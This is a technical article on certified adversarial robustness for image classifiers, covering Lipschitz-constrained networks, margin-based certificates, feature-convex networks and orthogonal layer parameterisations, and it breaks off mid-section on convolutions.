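# Certified robustness from network structure: Lipschitz-constrained and related neural networks

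## Perturbations, certificates and Lipschitz constants

A neural network that classifies images computes a score for every possible class and predicts the class with the highest score. For an ordinary network, it is hard to determine how far an image can change before the prediction changes, and the distance is often too small for a person to see. Lipschitz-constrained networks have layers designed so that the scores provably cannot change faster than a known rate as the input changes. The gap between the top two scores then gives a distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction, and computing that distance takes a single pass through the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, count about ten years of work on such models. Most of it concerns image classifiers.

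### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the phenomenon and found it in every network they examined. They took a correctly classified image x, picked a wrong class, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network assign x + r to that class while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser and still succeeded for every image.

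Accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to a network's vulnerability to optimised perturbations. In one comparison on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, the full range of a pixel. The digits became hardly readable, but about half of the classifications stayed correct. Optimised changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Many of these perturbations also caused errors in networks with different layers or training images.

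Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, which lets thousands of tiny changes, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the score. Their view led to a fast attack that moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient (the slope of the network's error with respect to that pixel). Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues showed in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) that perturbations computed on public models still mislead commercial vision-language models.

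Many researchers proposed defences and tested them against the best attacks of the day, but such tests have a poor record. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, leaving out those with proofs. Seven worked by depriving the attacker of a usable gradient. For instance, a defender might pass each image through a non-differentiable denoising step before classifying it, which stalls gradient-based attacks and makes the defence look strong. But because the denoised image is close to the original, an attacker can run the denoiser as usual in the forward direction and approximate the gradient well enough by treating the denoiser as if it did nothing. With this and two related techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

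Two years later Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen more published defences, even though the defenders had tested them with tailored attacks. Defences are hard to evaluate partly because an attacker needs only one perturbation that works, so a defender has to rule out all of them. Only a proof can do this, because a better search might succeed where an earlier one failed.

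### Norms, radii and certified accuracy

A robustness proof needs a definition of a "small" perturbation. A perturbation is a list of numbers δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d), one for each pixel value. Its Euclidean norm is its ordinary length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and its maximum norm is the largest single change, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. A guarantee covers all perturbations whose norm is at most some perturbation size ε, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses.

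On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values each, researchers commonly report Euclidean guarantees at ε = 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.141, 0.282 and 0.424), with pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over all 3,072 values changes each one by about 0.65 of a grey level out of 255. If it is concentrated in one value, that value changes by 36 levels. At 108/255, an even spread changes each value by just under two levels. These guarantees are modest compared with a typical maximum-norm test, which allows every value to change by 8 levels at once (ε = 8/255, or 0.031). A perturbation that uses this full allowance has a Euclidean length of 1.74, about twelve times 36/255.

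The true radius of an input is the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. A certified radius is a distance, computed by some method, within which the predicted class provably cannot change. A sound method never certifies a radius larger than the true one. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the true radius, because its perturbation is at least as long as the shortest one that changes the predicted class.

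Researchers evaluate a classifier on a test set with two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) at ε is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, 600 of them with a certified radius of at least 36/255. Its clean accuracy is 80% and its CRA at ε = 36/255 is 60%. If the best available attack of that size succeeds on 100 of the 800 images, the share that is both correctly classified and truly robust at that ε is between 60% and 70%. The lower bound comes from the certificates, so no future attack can reduce it.

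A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network labels a picture of a cat as a dog with a certified radius of 0.2, it labels every image within 0.2 of that picture as a dog. A classifier that gives the same answer to everything has an infinite true radius at every input but is useless, which is why CRA counts only correct predictions. Brau and colleagues add that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may resist every perturbation of a given size even if no one can prove it. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the exact distance from an input to the boundary between classes, but that distance may be tiny.

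### The Lipschitz constant

The certificates of constrained networks rest on one number. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. If L = 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3, wherever one starts. For a differentiable function with a single output, and with Euclidean distances, L is the steepest slope anywhere. In a classifier the condition applies to the scores. The predicted label itself jumps at the boundary between two classes, so it cannot obey any such bound. Dividing the lead of the top score by L gives the certified radius, up to a constant that depends on the norm.

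For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. It equals the largest singular value of W. In the maximum norm, the constant is the largest row sum of absolute values. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has constant √2 in the Euclidean norm and 2 in the maximum norm. Adding a fixed bias vector does not change either constant. Activation functions between the linear layers make the network nonlinear. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and has constant 1. Some commonly used values for these constants are too high. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrected the constant of the sigmoid activation from 1 to 1/4.

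A network applies its layers one after another, and for such chains there is a composition rule:

Lip(f∘g) ≤ Lip(f) · Lip(g).

The Lipschitz constant of the composition f∘g is at most Lip(f) Lip(g). The outputs of f differ by at most Lip(f) times the difference between its inputs. Those inputs are outputs of g, so they differ by at most Lip(g) times the difference between x and x′. Repeating this argument for each layer shows that the constant of a whole network is at most the product of the constants of its layers.

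This bound is always valid and takes little computation, but it is nearly useless for an ordinary trained network. Twenty layers of spectral norm 2, with ReLU between them, give a bound of 2²⁰, or about one million. A lead of 10 between the top two scores would then certify a radius of the order of 0.00001, more than ten thousand times smaller than 36/255. Bounds for real networks are similarly large. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds for the eight main layers of AlexNet, the best-known image classifier of the time, and found values between 2.75 and 11. Their product is about 793,000.

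Much of that number is an artefact of the product rule. The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Let g double the first coordinate and halve the second, and let f do the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the rule gives 4, yet f∘g returns its input unchanged and has constant 1. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) measured the gap for a small network with ordinary training. The layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the steepest slope found by a search. The search may have missed steeper slopes, so the bound was at most about 40 times too large. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation that an attack needed was 0.97, about 80 times as long. A large bound alone therefore cannot establish whether the network is fragile or the bound is loose.

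Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is computationally hard, and knowing it would not move the boundary between classes further from the data. The alternative is to change the network so that an easily computed upper bound on the constant becomes small.

### Constraints that hold for every parameter setting

A structural constraint is a way of building a layer so that its bound holds for every setting of the trainable parameters. For example, a layer with an unconstrained trainable matrix V can multiply its input by V/‖V‖₂ instead of V. The matrix it applies then has spectral norm 1 for any non-zero V. With twenty such layers and ReLU between them, the composition rule gives a bound of 1, compared with a million before. Researchers call the result a 1-Lipschitz network. The proof uses only the architecture, so the bound holds even if training went badly or the test images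 don't resemble the training images.

A penalty term in the training objective can discourage steep slopes at the training points. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, acknowledge that such methods perform well and are often easy to train. But the slope can still be steep where the penalty was not applied, so these methods don't provide the bound that a certificate needs.

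Three other approaches address the same threat. Adversarial training fits the network to perturbed images generated during training, which amounts to minimising the worst loss within distance ε of each training image. The attack used in training only approximates the worst case, so the method yields no guarantee, but it can work. Of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, one based on adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against maximum-norm perturbations of 0.031, and they could not refute its claims. Formal verification uses a solver to check whether any perturbation up to ε changes a finished network's prediction. Deciding this exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues recount, so the known methods can take prohibitively long on large networks. Faster verifiers simplify the problem and sometimes return "unknown". Randomized smoothing classifies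 many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, with a certified radius that grows with the winning class's share of the votes. It works with any base network, but each prediction requires many evaluations and the guarantee holds only with high probability. A structural bound is deterministic and needs one evaluation, but the constrained network can represent fewer functions than an unconstrained one.

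### Early work, 2013 to 2019

The idea dates from the paper that introduced the term "adversarial example". Szegedy and colleagues computed Lipschitz bounds for AlexNet and noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, though large bounds do not imply that they exist. They suggested penalising the bounds during training but did not try it.

*Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) showed that perturbations of size ε can raise a network's average loss by at most λΛε, where Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the network and λ that of the loss function. Because Λ can grow exponentially with depth, Cisse and colleagues limited it by keeping the weight matrices nearly orthogonal, with all singular values close to 1. After each training step, they applied a second update, W ← (1+β)W − βWWᵀW with a small β, to move each matrix back towards orthogonality. One such update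 restores orthogonality only approximately, and they measured robustness by attacking their networks, with encouraging results.

A later test was less encouraging. Tsuzuku and colleagues attacked several networks trained on photographs of house numbers, using Euclidean perturbations of size 0.5. A Parseval network kept 18% accuracy, slightly less than the 21% of a network with ordinary weight decay. They attributed this to batch normalization, a rescaling step between layers that can undo the effect of the constraint on the weights. Their own method included that step in the bound and trained the network to keep its lead large relative to the bound. The resulting network kept 55% accuracy under attack, while clean accuracy fell from 98% to 96%.

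Tsuzuku and colleagues also turned the bound into a certificate for each input, which mattered more for later work. On their small network, the new training method raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, and the layer-by-layer bound shrank to about 1.4 times the steepest slope found. The larger house-number network reached a median of only about 0.03. The constraint was not structural, because the bound depended on the weights that training produced.

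Anil and colleagues applied the Lipschitz constraint to each layer and studied how this affected the functions a network could represent. They found that a ReLU network cannot reproduce even the absolute value function if every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1, and they attributed this to gradients shrinking as they pass back through the layers. They instead combined orthogonal weight matrices with GroupSort, an activation that sorts its inputs in groups and keeps every value, and proved that norm-constrained networks of this kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function.

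## How a network's structure turns its output into a certified radius

A certificate uses the Lipschitz inequality to calculate how far the input must move before the scores change enough to alter the prediction.

### From margin to radius

The simplest case is a network with a single output f(x), which predicts class A when f(x) is positive and class B otherwise. Suppose f(x) = 0.6 and L = 2. At any input x′ that the network assigns to class B, the output is zero or negative, so it has fallen by at least 0.6. With a Lipschitz constant of 2, this takes a distance of at least 0.3. In symbols,

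‖x − x′‖ ≥ |f(x) − f(x′)| / L ≥ |f(x)| / L

for every x′ with the other label, so |f(x)|/L is a certified radius. The same argument works for an input in class B.

In practice, L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. A loose bound only shrinks the certified radius, but an L below the true constant can produce a false certificate. Even with the exact constant, the certified radius equals the true radius only if the output falls at the full rate L along the entire shortest path to the boundary.

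A classifier with more classes has a vector of scores F(x) = (F₁(x), …, F_C(x)), and L limits the length of the change in the whole vector. Let y be the predicted class and j a rival. A perturbation δ changes the scores by some vector Δ with ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂, and the lead F_y − F_j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. This difference is the inner product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead shrinks by at most √2·L·‖δ‖₂. The runner-up has the smallest lead to make up, which gives

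certified radius = margin / (√2·L).

The factor √2 arises because a change Δ of fixed length shrinks the lead most when it lowers the top score and raises the rival's by equal amounts. If Δ has length 1 and only the top score falls, the lead shrinks by 1. If the top score falls by 1/√2 and the rival's rises by 1/√2, Δ still has length 1 but the lead shrinks by √2, or about 1.41.

In the maximum norm, a change of size 1 in the output lets every score move by 1. The top score can fall by 1 while the rival rises by 1, so the lead can shrink by 2 and the radius is margin/(2L), with L measured in the maximum norm. Brau and colleagues give the formula for every p-norm, the family that includes the maximum norm. The radius is margin/(2^(1/q) L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and L is measured in the chosen norm. For p = 1, the norm that adds up the absolute changes, the factor 2^(1/q) is 1, because the two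 scores share a total change of 1 and the lead can shrink by at most that much.

The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both by ten, so the radius doesn't change, but the network appears much more confident. With two classes, softmax, the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, turns a lead of 0.5 into a probability of 62% and a lead of 5 into 99.3%.

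Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 photograph and two classifiers, an ordinary ResNet-56 (a common 56-layer image classifier) and a 1-Lipschitz network. The ResNet has a margin of 10.2 at this image. Moving the image in the direction in which the margin initially falls fastest reduces the margin to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, an average loss of about 146 per unit of distance. The 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34, thirty times smaller than the ResNet's, but this certifies a radius of about 0.24, within which no perturbation can change its prediction. Using L = 1 in the formula for the ResNet would give a radius of 7.2, about a hundred times too large.

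### One constant per pair of classes

The constant √2·L must hold for the worst pair of classes, and it is too pessimistic for most pairs. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, began with a separate Lipschitz bound K_i on each class's score. Within a distance ε, the top score F_j falls by at most K_j·ε and a rival F_i rises by at most K_i·ε, so the prediction is safe if F_j leads every rival F_i by more than (K_i + K_j)·ε. This condition assumes that a single perturbation can lower F_j and raise F_i by their maximum amounts at once.

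Their sharper version bounds the difference directly. Let K_ij be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of F_j − F_i. The argument for a single output then applies to each difference separately, and the certified radius is

min over all rivals i of (F_j(x) − F_i(x)) / K_ij.

The exact Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores is at most K_i + K_j and at most √2·L, and it is much smaller when the two scores tend to rise and fall together. Because each pair of classes has its own constant, a class other than the runner-up can set the certified radius. For example, if the runner-up trails the top class by 0.5 and the constant for that pair is 1, the radius for that pair is 0.5. If a third class trails by 0.6 but the constant for its pair is 2, the radius for that pair is only 0.3.

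Leino and colleagues built this test into the network as an additional output, equal to the largest value of F_i + K_ij·ε over all rivals. If the top score exceeds this output, the prediction is certified at ε; otherwise the network abstains. The additional output is also useful in training. Because the constants do not depend on the input, Leino and colleagues could compute them once, after training, and then certify all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds.

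These constants are easy to obtain when the last layer is linear. If g is the body, meaning everything before that layer, and the output matrix W has one row of weights w_i for each class, then F_i(x) = w_i · g(x) + b_i. The difference between two scores is (w_j − w_i) · g(x) plus a fixed number, so its Lipschitz constant is at most ‖w_j − w_i‖₂ times that of the body. With a 1-Lipschitz body, one divides each lead by the distance between the two classes' rows.

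Take a 1-Lipschitz body and three rows of length 1, with a cosine of 1/2 (an angle of 60 degrees) between any two of them. The scores are 3.1, 2.4 and 1.0, so the margin is 0.7. The spectral norm of W comes from the matrix WWᵀ, which has ones on the diagonal and 1/2 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 2, 1/2 and 1/2, so the spectral norm is √2, and the general formula gives 0.7/(√2 · √2) = 0.35. The per-class constants are 1 each and give the same result, 0.7/2 = 0.35. The distance between any two rows is √(1 + 1 − 2 · 1/2) = 1, so the pairwise formula gives 0.7/1 = 0.70. (The third class trails by 2.1 and plays no role.)

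The general formula loses half of the radius because the spectral norm here comes from a shift in the scores that can't change the prediction. The eigenvalue 2 belongs to the direction (1, 1, 1), in which all three scores rise or fall by the same amount, so every lead stays the same.

### A normalised last layer

Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks avoided the problem by making the output matrix orthogonal as well, so that its rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Any two rows are then √2 apart, and the pairwise formula gives the same radius as the general one. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) argues that this makes learning harder. Because its length is fixed, a row can raise the score of its class only by turning, and all the other rows (99 of them when there are 100 classes) then have to turn to stay perpendicular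 to it. Training on one class therefore disturbs what the network has learned about the others.

The pairwise certificate needs no constraint on W, but when Singla and colleagues left W unconstrained, its rows often grew long, the distances between them grew too, and the certificates shrank. They chose last-layer normalisation, which divides each row by its length before computing the scores and leaves its direction free. Two rows at an angle θ are then √(2 − 2cos θ) apart, a distance between 0 and 2.

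Multiplying all rows by the same factor would not change the radius, as in the example of multiplying the scores by ten, so long rows are not harmful in themselves. Fixing the row lengths presumably helps through its effect on training. Networks usually learn by minimising a loss that falls as the scores spread out. Longer rows spread the scores without moving any image further from the boundary, and fixed lengths prevent training from lowering the loss this way.

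On CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten, the change raised a 15-layer network's clean accuracy from 42.9% to 47.7% and its CRA at ε = 36/255 from 28.8% to 33.5%. The sharper certificate can't explain the gain in clean accuracy, because a certificate doesn't alter predictions, so the freer last layer must have helped the network learn. The deepest network, with 40 layers, gained the least, at 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 1.7 points of CRA. Singla and colleagues saw no significant gain on CIFAR-10, which fits their explanation that the number of constraints was the obstacle.

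### Certificates from convexity

All the constants so far are global, so a network that is steep in one remote region gets small radii everywhere, even at inputs where its scores change slowly. Leino and colleagues proved that, in principle, using a global constant need not mean certifying fewer points. Suppose a two-class network is certifiably robust at ε on a finite set of points, using its steepest slope near each point. Then any two of these points with different labels are more than 2ε apart. A new score can therefore be defined as the distance to a boundary halfway between the classes, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has slope 1 everywhere, so a single global constant certifies all the same points. The proof does not show that training will find such a function.

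Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, took another route and used only the slope at the input itself. A slope at one point normally says nothing about what the function does further away. For a convex function it does, because the graph of a convex function never dips below any of its tangents. If g is convex, then

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ

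for every δ, however large, where the gradient ∇g(x) lists the slopes of g with respect to each input value. Let the network predict a class, called the sensitive class, whenever g is positive. The term ∇g(x) · δ can't fall below −‖∇g(x)‖∗ · ‖δ‖, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm, the largest inner product that a vector can have with a perturbation of norm 1. So g stays positive for every perturbation shorter than

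g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖∗.

For Euclidean perturbations, the dual norm is also Euclidean. For the maximum norm, it is the sum of the absolute slopes, and for the norm that sums absolute changes, it is the largest absolute slope. The same trained network therefore has a certificate in each of these norms. The formula divides by zero only if the classifier is constant, because a zero gradient at a point where g is positive would make the tangent flat and g positive everywhere.

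The function g(y) = ‖y‖² − 1 is positive outside a ball of radius 1. Its slope at distance r from the origin is 2r, which is unbounded, so g has no finite global Lipschitz constant and margin/(√2·L) gives no positive radius. At distance 3, g is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is 8/6 = 1.33, while the true radius is 2. The tangent reaches zero too early because it keeps falling at the initial rate while g flattens toward the ball. The gap closes near the boundary (at distance 1.1 the certificate gives 0.095 and the true radius is 0.1), but very far away the certificate covers only about half of the true distance. The certificate also depends on which score the network has learned. The function ‖y‖ − 1 separates the same two regions and is also convex, but its slope is 1 everywhere outside the ball, so its certificate at distance 3 equals the true radius of 2.

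The method fails inside the ball, where g is negative. Certifying a point there requires an upper bound on how fast g can rise, but a tangent gives only a lower bound on g. At the origin, for example, g is −1 and its gradient is zero, so the formula |g|/‖∇g‖ would give an infinite radius, although the class changes at distance 1. Convexity can therefore certify only the class for which g is positive.

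One-sided protection is enough when attackers gain from only one kind of misclassification. A malware author wants the detector to label malware as clean, but nobody gains by disguising a clean file as malware. Spam filtering and fraud detection have the same asymmetry, and in all three cases the harmful class is the sensitive one.

### Building a convex network

Pfrommer and colleagues used the input-convex network, a design that Amos, Xu and Kolter popularised. Each hidden layer computes

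x⁽ˡ⁾ = ReLU(A⁽ˡ⁾x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + C⁽ˡ⁾x⁽⁰⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾),

where x⁽⁰⁾ is the input to the network. From the second layer on, no entry of A⁽ˡ⁾ may be negative. The matrices C⁽ˡ⁾, which feed the input directly into each layer, and the biases b⁽ˡ⁾ are free. The output layer has the same form without the ReLU.

One can check convexity layer by layer. The first layer applies ReLU to linear functions of the input, which gives convex functions. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and it stays convex after adding a linear function of the input. ReLU is convex and non-decreasing, so applying it also preserves convexity. A negative weight on a convex function would make that term concave, and the sum might no longer be convex. As with V/‖V‖₂, the guarantee holds for every parameter setting the architecture allows.

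The price is a restriction on the shape of the regions. The inputs with g ≤ 0 always form a convex set, so the network can't, for example, make a central cluster the sensitive class if the other class surrounds it in a ring. Any convex set that contains the ring also contains the centre. To get round this, Pfrommer and colleagues put a fixed feature map φ in front of the convex network, and call the combination a feature-convex network. Their map appends the absolute values of the inputs, φ(x) = (x, |x|). In two dimensions, the score c − |x₁| − |x₂| is positive near the centre and, for a suitable c, negative on the ring. It is not convex in x, but it is linear in the features and therefore convex in them. The certificate becomes

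g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖∗),

and so combines a tangent bound for g with a Lipschitz bound for φ. For this map Lip(φ) is at most √2 in the Euclidean norm and 1 in the maximum norm.

Even without the feature map, an input-convex ReLU network can in principle classify every cat and dog in the CIFAR-10 training set correctly. Pfrommer and colleagues tried to reconstruct each cat as a weighted average of the 5,000 dogs, and each dog from the cats, and failed for every image. A convex set can therefore contain all the dogs and no cats, which is enough for such a network to exist. The network they trained classified only 73.4% of the training set correctly, and they leave closing this gap as an open problem.

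The method can handle more than two classes if only one is sensitive. The sensitive class's score must be convex and all the others concave (the negative of a convex function), so that its lead over each other class is convex. If all the scores were convex, their differences would generally be neither convex nor concave, and no certificate would follow. A simpler solution is to let a feature-convex network separate the sensitive class from the rest and leave finer distinctions to an ordinary network. Pfrommer and colleagues tried this with 24 families of malware and a set of mock clean files. The convex network decided whether a file was malware, a standard network then named the family, and the combined accuracy was 96.5%. The certificates cover only the first decision, which is the one an attacker cares about.

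### Experiments with feature-convex networks

Pfrommer and colleagues ran their main comparison on four two-class problems: handwritten threes against eights, shirts against T-shirts, CIFAR-10 cats against dogs, and one family of malware, with each file stored as an image of 512 × 512 bytes. Adding a constant to g enlarges every certified radius but lowers accuracy on the other class. To make the comparison fair, they shifted each classifier's threshold until it was equally accurate on both classes.

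The convex networks did best against perturbations measured by the sum of absolute changes. Their radii matched or exceeded those of all the alternatives on all four problems, and on malware they were about a hundred times as large as those from randomized smoothing. In the Euclidean and maximum norms, their radii were comparable to those of specialised methods but not better. A likely reason is that the radius depends on the dual norm of the slopes. For the sum of absolute changes, it depends on the largest single slope, which tends to shrink as images get bigger and each pixel matters less. For the maximum norm, it depends on the sum of all slopes, which grows with the number of pixels.

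Computing a certificate takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass for the gradient. This took between 1.6 and 3 milliseconds per input. Randomized smoothing took 2 to 6 seconds on the three smaller problems and almost two minutes on malware. A formal verifier was the only method that rivalled the convex networks when perturbations were measured by the sum of absolute changes, but it needed 6 to 9 seconds to check a single radius and was practical only for a smaller network. A network with orthogonal layers was faster than the convex one on handwritten digits, at 0.5 milliseconds, but took 44 milliseconds on cats and dogs, where the convex network needed 1.8.

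For the malware certificates, each byte becomes a pixel value between 0 and 1, so changing one byte adds at most 1 to the sum of absolute changes. A radius of r therefore means that the file will still be detected if an attacker rewrites any r bytes, rounded down. Pfrommer and colleagues don't expect much immediate practical impact, because an attacker who reorders unrelated instructions can change many bytes without changing what the program does.

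## Linear and convolutional layers that never stretch a difference

The simplest way to keep a network's Lipschitz bound small is to keep every layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1. The usual activations already satisfy this, so the main task is to constrain the linear layers, whose largest singular value must not exceed 1. Many linear layers are designed to have all singular values equal to 1. A layer with this property is orthogonal and preserves the distance between any two inputs, whereas other 1-Lipschitz layers may shrink it.

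### Three places for the constraint

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether they impose the constraint through the training loss, a formula that produces the weights, or the optimiser.

The oldest approach adds a penalty to the loss. For a weight matrix W, the penalty is a multiple of the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which is zero only if W preserves all lengths. Parseval networks use their second update to reduce this penalty. Brau and colleagues show that one gradient step on the penalty, with the right step size, equals one step of the Björck iteration, a classical algorithm that converges to the nearest orthogonal matrix. Running the iteration to the end after every weight update would take too much computation, so Parseval training stops early and may leave the spectral norm slightly above 1.

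A nearly orthogonal W can still support a certificate if its deviation from orthogonality is measured. If the spectral norm of WᵀW − I is at most e, then W stretches no vector by more than a factor of √(1 + e). With e = 0.01 in each of twenty layers, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.10, and the certified radii shrink by about a tenth. But the penalty alone does not keep e small.

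In the second approach, parameterisation, a formula Φ turns a free trainable matrix V into a weight matrix W = Φ(V) with a spectral norm of at most 1. One example is Φ(V) = V/‖V‖₂. Training requires evaluating Φ and its gradient for every layer at every step. After training, W can usually be computed once and stored. Brau and colleagues place most of the literature in this category.

The third approach starts with orthogonal weight matrices and changes the optimiser so that every update keeps them orthogonal. The layers can then use the weights directly, without a formula to make them orthogonal. LipNeXt, an image classifier from 2026, works this way.

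### Formulas for dense layers

In a dense layer, every output depends on every input through a single matrix, so the formulas are easy to compare. The table shows eight of them applied to the matrix V with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), whose singular values are 1.62 and 0.62. A stands for V − Vᵀ. Both singular values of a rotation are 1.

| Method | Weight matrix W | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
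| Spectral normalisation | V / ‖V‖₂ | singular values 1 and 0.38 |
| Almost-orthogonal rescaling (AOL) | VD, where D rescales the columns | singular values 1 and 0.41 |
| Björck iteration | start with V / ‖V‖₂, repeat W ← W + ½W(I − WᵀW) | singular values 1 and 0.9997 after five steps |
| Polar factor (LOT) | V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) | rotation by 27° |
| Cholesky | L⁻¹V, where VVᵀ = LLᵀ | rotation by 45° |
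| Matrix exponential | exp(A) | rotation by 57° |
| Cayley transform | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | rotation by 90° |
| Block reflector (BRO) | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | rotation by 180° |

Spectral normalisation divides all singular values by the largest one, so the ratios between them stay the same. To find the largest, programs usually multiply a vector by V and Vᵀ in turn and measure how much it grows. This estimate approaches the true value from below, so if the program stops too early, W has a norm slightly above 1.

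AOL avoids computing the spectral norm by dividing column i of V by the square root of the sum of absolute values in row i of VᵀV. In the example, VᵀV has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the first column is divided by √2 and the second by √3. The rescaled matrix is W = VD, where D is the diagonal matrix of scaling factors, so WᵀW = D(VᵀV)D has the same eigenvalues as D²VᵀV. The absolute values in each row of D²VᵀV add up to exactly 1, so this matrix cannot enlarge any vector in the maximum norm, and none of its eigenvalues exceeds 1. The singular values of W are the square roots of these eigenvalues, so they are also at most 1.

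The method needs no iteration and no matrix inversion, but W is orthogonal only if the columns of V are already perpendicular. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that AOL layers are nearly orthogonal after training, even if they do not start that way.

Small singular values harm deep networks most. Suppose twenty copies of the spectrally normalised example are stacked with no activations between them. Each copy has norm 1, so the composition rule gives a bound of 1. But a vector whose length one copy preserves comes out in a direction that the next copy shrinks, and the true Lipschitz constant of the stack is only 0.0013. With the AOL matrix it is 0.0044, and with any of the rotations it is exactly 1. A certificate for the first stack based on the bound of 1 would be valid but about 750 times smaller than one based on the true constant. Gradients shrink by at least the same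 factor on their way back through the stack, so the early layers would hardly learn.

The Björck iteration raises small singular values toward 1. Each step replaces a singular value σ with 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, which leaves 1 unchanged. Successive steps take 0.38 to 0.55, 0.74, 0.91, 0.99 and 0.9997. Very small values grow by only about 50% per step, so a singular value of 0.001 needs about twenty steps. In *Orthogonium*, a software library of such layers, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) report that 12 to 25 steps are enough in practice.

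This iteration converges to the polar factor, which is the orthogonal matrix closest to V and so changes the free parameters as little as possible. Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) computes it with ten rounds of Newton's method, a faster iteration for the inverse square root. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that this step is unstable and fails, even in 64-bit arithmetic, if the singular values of V differ too much in size. A layer initialised with a common random scheme instead of the identity matrix was not orthogonal.

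The Cholesky method takes less computation. It is equivalent to taking the rows of V in order, subtracting from each its components along earlier rows, and scaling the remainder to length 1. The first row therefore keeps its direction, and the last is made perpendicular to all the others. In the example, the rows become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The method fails if the rows are linearly dependent, so Boissin and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity to VVᵀ, which leaves the singular values slightly below 1.

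The matrix exponential and the Cayley transform both start from A = V − Vᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning Aᵀ = −A. The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. The exponential can produce every rotation but no reflection. It is an infinite series, I + A + A²/2! + …, which a computer has to cut short.

The Cayley transform replaces the series with one matrix inversion. It cannot produce an eigenvalue of −1, because I + W equals 2(I + A)⁻¹, which is always invertible. In two dimensions, this means that no off-diagonal entry in A, however large, gives a 180° rotation. An entry of 1 gives 90° and an entry of 10 gives 169°.

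The block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer splits each vector into two parts. It reverses the part in the space spanned by the columns of V and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. If V is square and invertible, its columns span the whole space, so W is −I whatever V contains, as in the table. Lai and colleagues, who introduced the layer, therefore give V between an eighth and a half as many columns as rows. The matrix to invert is then small, and no iteration is needed.

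W is always symmetric, with eigenvalues of only 1 and −1, so a single BRO layer cannot perform a quarter turn in the plane, although two reflections in a row can. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue from experiments that deep networks of BRO layers are about as expressive as those built with older methods.

### Why an orthogonal kernel is not enough

Image classifiers rely mainly on convolutions. At each position of the image, a convolutional layer takes a patch of k × k pixels, with all their channels (the values stored at each pixel, such as red, green and blue in the input), and multiplies it by the same small matrix, the reshaped kernel. Making this matrix orthogonal does not make the layer orthogonal.

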